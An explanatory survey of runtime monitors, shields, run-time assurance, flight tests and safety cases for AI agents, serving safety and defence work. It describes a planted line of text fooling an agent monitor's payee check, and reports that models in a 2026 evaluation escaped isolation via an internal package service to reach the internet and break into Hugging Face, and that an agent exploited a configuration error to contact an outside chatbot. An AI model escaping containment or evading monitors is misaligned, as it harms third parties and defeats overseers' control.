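In the AgentSpec experiments, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids where it would be unsafe, it banned all pouring, including watering plants. When asked to protect critical configuration files, it sometimes covered only the files named in its examples. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs but missed about three in ten unsafe cases with the household robot.

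MENTOR tries to catch such errors by having one agent write the rules while another writes sample runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares the rules with the labels, and the agents revise their work until the two agree or the loop reaches a limit. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the rules correct. All the agents use the same model, Claude Opus 5, so a misreading they share would go unnoticed.

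The facts that a rule is applied to are as hard to get right as the rule itself. Before VeriGuard's proved function can run, a language model has to extract the function's inputs from the agent's messages. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the model reads a request to email two people, one of whom is identified only by name, and the expected output includes a guessed address for that person. If the guess is a company address and the real one is not, the function will approve an email that it should block.

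Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how much such checks depend on the record of facts. They checked recorded runs against five rules of the form "no destructive action without earlier approval". The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. On the AgentDojo benchmark, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking.

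On a second collection of 483 attacks, three monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same 347, so better logic would not have helped. Misreading tool names had a larger effect. The software treated "ack" as a sign of approval, but "ack" also appears in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

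Attackers can also supply false facts. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checks where a payee's details came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter version, which accepted the details only from the lookup that produced them, stopped this evasion without adding false alarms.

If a task involves 20 facts and a language model mislabels one fact in 200, up to 10% of tasks could end in a violation, even if the monitor evaluates its rules perfectly. This figure follows from the error bound for wrong labels in the section on norms.

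Engineers can avoid some of the translation. In *AgentLTL* (2026), people write temporal rules directly in terms of the tools and their inputs, so there is no ordinary-language version to translate. An identity check can return "confirmed" or "failed" in a fixed field rather than in a paragraph. But some rules concern meaning, and a monitor that checks only an email's recipient and subject cannot determine whether the message is misleading.

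### Proving what an agent makes

Agents can also produce things that are much easier to verify than the agents' own behaviour. For example, an agent could write a software library together with a proof that programs built from it never crash with a memory error.

A separate program can check the proof, so users do not have to trust the agent. The library's code is fixed and has a precise meaning, and no language model has to interpret events while the code runs. People still have to choose a property worth proving, since a program can meet a weak specification without doing what it was meant to do, as Tan's puzzle program did.

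Such a proof covers the library but not the agent's behavior while it worked. An agent could write a correct proof and also email a user's private files to a stranger. A monitor might block the email, but it could not establish that the code was correct. VeriGuard uses both methods. It proves a property of a program that one agent wrote, then uses that program to control what another agent does. The proof covers the program's decision for any given input, but not whether the input describes what the second agent is about to do.

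Engineers can connect the two more firmly with a rule such as "no software release before the proof checker accepts the proof". This rule has the same form as the payment rule, but it depends on a program's output instead of a language model's reading of a message. The monitor also has to check that the accepted proof is for the software version the agent is about to release, just as it must not let Ben's confirmation release Ana's payment.

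## From simulation to working systems: obstacles and field evidence

A monitor can block a payment and leave the money where it is, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. If the monitor rejects the learned controller's command, a backup controller has to fly the aircraft. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. It combines reinforcement learning with a verified monitor and backup, but does not use argumentation.

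### A monitor and a trusted backup

Run-time assurance has three parts: an untrusted controller, usually a neural network, a backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the condition for switching:

- If the untrusted controller's command leads to a state in the safe set, the system carries it out.
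- Otherwise, the system carries out the backup's command.

This works like a post-posed shield, but with equations of motion instead of a list of states. Engineers can define the safe set with a formula in advance, or the monitor can test each state by simulating the backup. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, use simulation for a pendulum that must stay within one radian of upright. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor takes these steps:

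1. Simulate the learned command for one step. If the pendulum passes the limit, switch to the backup.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup for up to 100 more steps.
3. If the pendulum stays within the limit throughout, carry out the learned command. Otherwise, switch to the backup.

The monitor allows a learned command only if its simulation shows that the backup controller could still recover the pendulum afterwards. So if it rejects the next command, it has already simulated the recovery. The simulation covers only five seconds. To guarantee safety beyond that, it must end in a region where the backup provably keeps the system safe from then on.

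A monitor can change the command as little as possible instead of switching, using the projection method from the section on shields. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) extends the idea to temporal-logic tasks. In that work, the controller may leave the region that the backup covers if it first shows that doing so is safe. A more limited backup takes less work to develop but requires the controller to show more in real time.

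### Whether agents come to rely on the backup

Like an agent trained with a shield, one trained with an active backup may never learn to be safe without it. To find out, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in simulation, then tested each with and without the backup. They used the pendulum and a docking task in two and three dimensions, in which a spacecraft must come within 20 metres of another at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

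The table shows results for PPO agents whose monitor simulated the backup. Each row covers ten agents with 100 test runs each. The penalty is a small loss of reward whenever the backup intervenes.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with backup | Success without backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
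| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent. Agents with identical settings differed depending on the random numbers used in training. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

As in Krasowski and colleagues' drone experiment, it also mattered whether the agent learned from the commands it proposed or the ones that were executed. When PPO agents learned from the executed commands, the pendulum stayed up with the backup, which intervened in about 28 of 200 steps. Without the backup, the pendulum stayed up for only 65 steps on average.

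Agents can succeed often and still behave unsafely. In two-dimensional docking with a formula for the safe set, agents trained with the backup but no penalty succeeded in 85% of runs when tested with the backup and 83% without it. In the tests without it, they broke the speed limits in 155 of 230 steps on average. Agents trained with neither a backup nor a penalty broke the limits in 132 of 261 steps, so training with the backup was not the main cause. Agents trained with a penalty averaged about one violation per run, whether or not they had trained with the backup.

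Even an active backup did not ensure successful docking. An agent can obey the backup's speed limit and still crash. The limit falls as the spacecraft approaches, but at a distance of 20 metres it is still 0.24 metres per second, and any speed above 0.2 at that distance counts as a crash in this task.

For agents that must work without a backup, Hamilton and colleagues found it most effective to train without one and penalize violations. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend training with a backup and penalizing each intervention.

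A controller's dependence on a backup matters less if the backup stays on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to choose both a command and the time until the next one. Longer intervals reduce communication. Disabling the backup and its penalty shortened the interval for balancing a pole on a cart from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, so the backup apparently allowed the controller to wait longer between commands.

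### Field evidence from aircraft

Collision avoidance systems already supervise human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind that warns pilots about other aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre. Commercial aircraft carry a version of it. Another kind predicts collisions with the ground, then levels the wings and pulls the aircraft up.

ACAS X, a newer system for avoiding other aircraft, takes its advice from a table that engineers compute by optimizing over an MDP. This method is closely related to reinforcement learning but uses a model instead of experience. Because the table is fixed before the flight, researchers can check its advice in advance, and have done so with theorem proving.

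Learned agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous control. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023). In 2022, agents flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours against simulated opponents, The Debrief reported. The first flight against a crewed aircraft took place in September 2023, according to Aerospace America.

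Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the programme changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In the dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but did not need to during any dogfight.

This is evidence from testing and monitoring, not proof. Even if no failures occurred in 17 hours, a constant rate of one failure every six hours would still be compatible with that record at 95% confidence.

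In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a provably safe filter on the same aircraft, with a human pilot in place of the AI agent. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and computes h, the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

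The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, which leaves the pilot in control, and reaches 1 when the margin is zero, which gives the backup full control. Suppose the pilot rolls towards restricted airspace at 20 degrees per second, and the backup commands a roll of 10 degrees per second away from it. With λ = 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the airspace, but at only 5 degrees per second, while with λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 7 degrees per second.

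Over five flights, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the restricted airspace, and completed all 14 planned tests. In earlier tests of the same kind of filter, a small drone under human command stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall.

Learned agents and a provably safe filter have both flown on the X-62A, but in separate tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a collision-avoidance filter in a simulation of the aircraft.

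The latest flights came closer to combining them. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two test programmes in April 2026. In one, an AI agent intercepted an airborne target using live infrared data. In the other, engineers installed a third-party agent and tested safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by the user. Kohler mentions no proof behind these rules.

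Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. It does not explain how the company trained the agent or whether it verified any part of it. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10.5%, at 95% confidence.

| Test | Date | Extent | Status of the learned part |
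|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A against simulated and crewed opponents | 2022–2023 | 21 flights | tested, with safety pilots as monitors |
| X-62A with a provably safe filter | September 2024 | 14 tests in five flights | no learned part |
| X-62A with an infrared sensor | 2026 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | tested, with no published proof |

None of these projects reports using argumentation. The agents in earlier sections that learned from arguments or norms ran in games and small simulations. The argumentation platform rAIson is closer to commercial use, but it does not train an agent.

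### Differences between the model and the aircraft

The filter tests on the X-62A show that a proof can hold for the model but not for the aircraft. The filter had to keep the g-force between 0.2 and 4 g. Its commands always stayed within these limits, but the measured g-force exceeded them by fractions of a g.

The model treats the aircraft as a single point whose g-force approaches the commanded value without overshooting, but the real controls behave in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues still count these tests as successes, since the pilot had asked for far more than 4 g. They suggest adding a safety margin or using a more detailed model. For example, if the overshoot never exceeded 0.3 g, limiting the command to 3.7 g would keep the real value from exceeding 4 g.

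The model also left out changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the filter had no limit that would have prevented this.

An agent trained in simulation has the same problem, but without a proof that identifies which assumptions to check. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls it critical to fly such agents to measure how the simulator differs from live flight. As an intermediate step, the 2024 simulation study tested its filter on a more detailed model that engineers had built from flight data.

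### Sensors and incomplete information

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists what the X-62A tests still lacked, including real sensors and uncooperative opponents. The 2026 infrared tests did use a real sensor. Lockheed Martin gives no error rate for it, so we cannot tell from the 27 intercepts how well the agent handles wrong data.

If engineers know the largest possible sensor error, the monitor can allow for it. The NASA study *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) uses the example of a car gearbox that learns when to shift. The engine must not exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the sensor is accurate to within 5%. The sensor can read as low as 5,700 rpm when the engine is running at 6,000, so the monitor has to intervene at a reading of 5,700.

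The gearbox controller also receives the engine speed only in steps of 500 rpm. A monitor with the same information couldn't distinguish a safe speed of 5,600 rpm from an unsafe 5,900, so it would have to intervene at 5,500. As with Alcaraz's taxi, coarse information reduces performance even when the sensor works as specified.

A margin does not help if a sensor misses an object entirely. The earlier error bound for wrong labels covers that case. The problem does not arise in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments on dependence, because their agents always observe the full state.

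### Computing time

A safe command must arrive in time to be useful, but processors that can withstand radiation in space are usually old designs and much slower than current ones. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) therefore timed learned controllers and safety filters on three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant one. The task was to inspect another spacecraft, and the controllers had two layers of 256 neurons.

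The controller and a filter with a predefined safe set together took less than 20 milliseconds. All the controllers and most of the filters took well under a second. Filters that simulate a backup have more to compute, and filters designed for slow update rates often need a slower type of solver.

The acceptable delay depends on the vehicle. The spacecraft in this study has a mass of 12 kilograms and a maximum thrust of one newton along each axis, so its speed along an axis changes by at most about 0.08 metres per second in one second. The aircraft in the X-62A dogfights came within 610 metres of each other, and if the 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, they approached each other by 536 metres every second. A filter that takes one second might be fast enough for the spacecraft but not for the fighter.

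These were bench tests on the ground. They did not include radiation-hardened processors, which are the most resistant type and suit long missions.

### Tasks with deadlines

A working robot has to do more than avoid accidents. It may also have to recharge before its battery runs out, including during training. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, write such requirements in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to temporal logic. In this notation, F means "at some point" and G means "always", and the brackets give the time window:

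G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 ∨ charger 2)

At every time from 0 to 210, the robot must reach one of the two chargers within the next 90 steps. The chargers move, and the robot does not know their future paths. A filter therefore keeps track of the spare time in the worst case:

spare time = time left − worst-case distance / guaranteed speed

Suppose a charger is 30 metres away and can move at up to 0.5 metres per second, and the robot has 60 seconds left to reach it. The charger could be 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 metres away by the deadline. The robot can drive at 2 metres per second, but wind may slow it by up to 0.5, so the trip takes up to 60 / 1.5 = 40 seconds. The learned policy can use the 20 spare seconds to earn reward, and as they run out, the filter increasingly steers the robot towards the charger.

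In simulation, the robot satisfied this specification 99.56% of the time during training. A harder specification also required it to stay with two randomly moving targets for ten steps each, within set time windows. The robot satisfied that one 95.2% of the time. In both cases it earned less reward than an unconstrained agent, because it had to leave the rewarding area.

Most failures were late arrivals. When the robot can't move fast enough to meet the filter's condition, the filter relaxes the condition by as little as possible. A theorem bounds the delay, but the bound depends on how far the filter relaxes the condition, which nobody knows in advance. The method also assumes the robot can immediately move in any direction. A car or an aircraft would need a different calculation that accounts for the time it takes to turn.

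### Software for building shields

Until recently, anyone who wanted to shield an agent against probabilistic risks had to do much of the programming by hand. The shield generator Tempest produced a table of safe actions, and users had to connect it to their training software themselves. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present Tempestpy, a Python library that automates this connection:

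1. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and a risk threshold.
2. The library computes the risk of each action in each state, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.
3. During training, the library either hides the actions above the threshold from the agent or replaces them.

The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. This function needs the value of every variable in the model, which is a problem when information is incomplete. For a collection of grid worlds, the library generates the model automatically and needs no translation function.

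Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on two of these grid worlds. In one, where slippery tiles lie next to lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents rarely fell in. In the other, the shielded agent learned to reach its goal while avoiding an adversary, but the unshielded agent did not.

The threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole run, so small risks can add up to more than the threshold, as with the δ-shield. The test with the adversary used a threshold of zero, which avoids this if the agent starts in a state with a risk-free action.

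The library also has to list every state, which limits it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models for robotics software. Until then, users outside the grid worlds have to write the model, which takes considerable expertise.

### How far a simple monitor goes

Since a monitor can override any controller, some engineers see little need to verify the learned part. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) observes that verification methods have historically lagged years or decades behind new control methods. A monitor lets engineers use a new controller before anyone can verify it.

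A monitor also remains valid when someone retrains the controller, unlike a proof about a neural network. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the X-62A's safety system lets a team update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

A monitor works when people can state the danger as a limit on something measurable. Van Wesel and Goodloe contrast the requirement that aircraft stay 1,000 feet apart vertically with rules such as "do not behave erratically", which are hard to turn into a formula. If nobody can write the rule precisely, proving that the network follows it is no easier than building a monitor.

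A stronger reason for deeper verification is that there may be no suitable backup. A level turn keeps the X-62A out of restricted airspace, but it could take the aircraft into the path of an opponent 2,000 feet away. Singletary and colleagues note that avoiding nearby aircraft would require an evasive manoeuvre as the backup. Human safety pilots served as the backup in the dogfights, but an uncrewed aircraft would have no pilot on board to do this.

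A monitor also doesn't make the learned controller useful. In one variant tested in *Learning When to Act*, the monitor overrode the controller in 80.6% of steps, so the backup was in control most of the time. Where a verified backup exists, it makes sense to verify the monitor and the backup first, and to test how often they intervene. Proving that the system also completes its task requires more, such as the certificates Mandal and colleagues built for docking.

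## Building the safety argument for deployment

Whoever permits a robot to enter service needs more than a verified monitor and backup. The proof covers one property of a model, so they also need reasons to believe that the model matches the robot and that the property is enough. An assurance case, also called a safety case, sets out those reasons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. Engineers, managers and regulators read assurance cases, whereas programs evaluated the arguments in earlier sections to reward or restrict an agent.

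Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, concluded that verification alone is too narrow a basis for assurance. Verification checks that software meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification meets the users' needs. Winikoff's example is a proof that a robot clearing rubbish from a grid will eventually finish. The proof uses a measure of the work left, which counts rubbish on the floor at full weight, rubbish the robot is holding at half weight, and a high value for each unexplored cell. Picking up, dropping and sensing all lower the measure, and the robot never moves twice in a row, so it must eventually finish. But the basic model has no battery, so a real robot could run out of power halfway through without contradicting the proof.

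### A short case for a shielded robot

Take the delivery robot whose shield lets it use the dock, the yard and the gate but keeps it off the icy ramp. A short case for it could look like this:

| Part | Purpose | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | states what the case has to support | the chance of a crash in a shift of 1,000 steps is at most 1% |
| Context | sets the conditions for the claim | one robot, in this yard, with the present map |
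| Strategy | divides the claim into smaller ones | treat crashes with correct labels and crashes after a wrong label separately |
| Evidence: proof | supports a smaller claim | with correct labels, no allowed action can lead to a crash in the model |
| Evidence: test | supports a smaller claim | 300,000 independent steps without a wrong label |
| Defeater | records a reason for doubt | on frosty mornings the whole yard may be icy, which the model leaves out |

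The proof shows that the risk is zero when the labels are correct. The test shows with 95% confidence that at most one step in 100,000 has a wrong label, which adds at most 1% to the risk over a shift. The claim follows if the model includes every possible outcome. The defeater is a doubt about that condition, which more testing on dry days would not resolve.

Engineers could add the frost to the model. Every action in the yard might then end with the robot on the ice, so the shield would keep it in the dock all year. They could instead narrow the context to temperatures above 3°C. The robot could then work on most days, but the safety case would need new evidence that the thermometer works and that the robot stays in the dock at or below 3°C. Until they do one or the other, the safety case does not support deployment.

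### Defeaters and formal attacks

Defeaters work much like attacks in an argumentation framework. Let S be the claim that the robot is safe enough, F the doubt about frost, and T the rule that keeps the robot in the dock below 3°C. F attacks S, and T attacks F. Without T, the grounded extension is {F}, so S is not accepted. Adding T changes the extension to {T, S}, which includes the safety claim.

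Missing evidence has a different effect in an argumentation framework than in an assurance case. The framework's grounded extension contains every argument that nothing attacks, so S could be accepted even if nobody had tested the labels. In an assurance case, a claim without evidence is unsupported. To get the same result from a framework, an engineer has to add an argument such as "nobody has tested the labels", which attacks S until a test result defeats the added argument.

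Formal attacks are also all or nothing, so F defeats S even if the yard freezes only once in 20 years. A reviewer could instead accept such a rare frost as a remaining risk and record who accepted it. That flexibility is useful, but two reviewers can then reach different decisions from the same case. Both structures also omit any doubt that nobody raised.

### Six stages for a wheeled vehicle

AMLAS is a method for building the safety argument for a machine-learning component while developing the component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL combines a learned agent, a model checker and an argument, but people rather than a program judge whether the argument holds.

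One example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 0.1 probability of hitting an obstacle.

| Stage | Result for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | the three requirements |
| 2. Requirements for the learned component | unchanged, because the learned controller has full control of the vehicle |
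| 3. Data management | separate plans for training, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Learning | a policy that passed the developers' tests |
| 5. Verification | passed in general, failed near the obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | not reached |

Stage 3 differs most from the original method. A reinforcement learner generates its data by acting, so engineers have no fixed dataset to inspect as they would with a supervised learner. The team must therefore justify the simulator and how it places objects. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers are not allowed to see during development.

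The model checker is first used at stage 5. The verification team ran 5,000 trials and grouped the vehicle's states by its remaining energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and the status of its mission. The team built a Markov chain from the observed transitions between these groups and analysed it with PRISM. The team also ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started near the obstacle.

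| Measure | Developers' tests | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3. This weakness did not show in the model checker's overall figure because that figure averages over all starting positions.

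The margin on the success rate is also thin. PRISM's 60.4% is exact for the chain, but the chain itself is estimated from 5,000 trials. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be below 60%. The general collision rate is clearly below its limit.

No result in the table supports the second requirement, because it limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission and the team measured only averages. If four missions in five spent 5 steps there and the fifth spent 57, the average would be 15.4, but a fifth of the missions would break the 20-step limit. To check the requirement, the team could add a counter for unsafe steps to the Markov chain and compute the probability that it exceeds 20.

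The paper's printed formulas also reverse the requirements for collisions and success. They define status 2 as a collision and status 3 as reaching the goal, but require status 2 with a probability of at least 0.6 and status 3 with a probability of at most 0.1. The results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text, but a model checker would check the wrong formula without detecting the mistake. A reviewer should record it as a defeater until somebody has inspected the code.

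Even a perfect result at stage 5 could not show that a 60% success rate is good enough or that the simulator matches a real vehicle. AMLAS-RL leaves the question of an acceptable success rate to the wider safety case. Stage 6 partly addresses the simulator's match to a real vehicle by testing the policy within the whole system. These tests might show, for example, that the vehicle has learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

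### Looking for hazards

The trials near the obstacle were useful because somebody suspected trouble there. Hazard analysis systematically finds such situations. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) presents a seven-step process, funded by the US Army, that runs from requirements through training and evaluation to use. The process starts again when new requirements are found in use.

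The process includes a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method that examines how each control action in a system could cause harm. STPA needs a diagram of separate controllers and commands, but a learned policy goes straight from sensor readings to actions. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the agent's task into subtasks by hand. For each subtask, they look for four kinds of unsafe action:

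- The agent does not act when it should.
- It acts in the wrong context.
- It acts too early or too late.
- It stops too soon.

Researchers then disturb the simulation, for instance with sensor noise, delayed inputs or changes in the environment, and measure how often the agent fails. A drone that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles succeeded in 100% of runs under normal conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After the researchers added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95%.

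In an assurance case, the 55% would be evidence for a defeater, and the retraining would be the response to it. That response is incomplete because retraining produces a new policy, while the 100% and 90% figures are for the old one, and the researchers report no new figures for those conditions. They also do not give the number of runs. If there were 20 per condition, which would fit the round percentages, 19 successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 75%. Combining the analysis with formal verification is future work.

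### What the rules require

Aviation has the strictest numerical safety targets. For large aeroplanes, European and US certification rules require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and never result from a single fault. The regulators' guidance defines "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. The single-fault rule favours adding an independent monitor and backup over relying on a learned controller alone.

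Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace code to requirements. This works for hand-written programs, but no individual weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement.

The functional-safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, requires a safety case. Imrie and colleagues note that such standards have not addressed the peculiarities of machine learning, and cite an analysis that proposed changes to ISO 26262 for this reason. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk.

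The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and to test it against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. Providers of systems that keep learning in service must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later learning. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU legislation. None of these texts requires a formal proof, so a developer can use one as evidence but must still argue that it is relevant.

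### Safety cases for training language models

Developers of large AI models have begun to borrow the format. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

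卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety case for a training run must cover the training meant to align the model with its developers' intentions, the isolation of the model, and the monitoring of its actions. Senior research and safety leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

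OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the approach from research to employee use and then to public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they did not yet meet its standards.

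During research, the argument rests mainly on isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes failures that tested both. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had used an internal service for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. Any claim that they were isolated depended on that service being secure, much as the robot's case depends on a yard without frost.

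In September, an agent exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI's new system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also pauses work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and give the order, so the safety argument also needs evidence about detection.

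### Confirmation bias

Anyone who sets out to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, criticizes safety cases for this and argues that analysts should look for ways a system can be unsafe. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

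Supporters of safety cases reply that the format can require a search for counter-evidence, for example by recording defeaters. OpenAI's guidelines add a dissent report, in which another team member looks for flaws in the case and the training team has to respond. AMLAS-RL hides the verification plan from the developers, and in the vehicle example the independent team's trials exposed the weakness near the obstacle.

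This reply has limits, because in the same example both teams made the same mistake despite being independent. They compared an average with a limit that applied to every mission. A dissenting colleague at the same company may also share assumptions and an interest in finishing the run.

Outside reviewers are less likely to share that interest, but they need enough access to find problems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.
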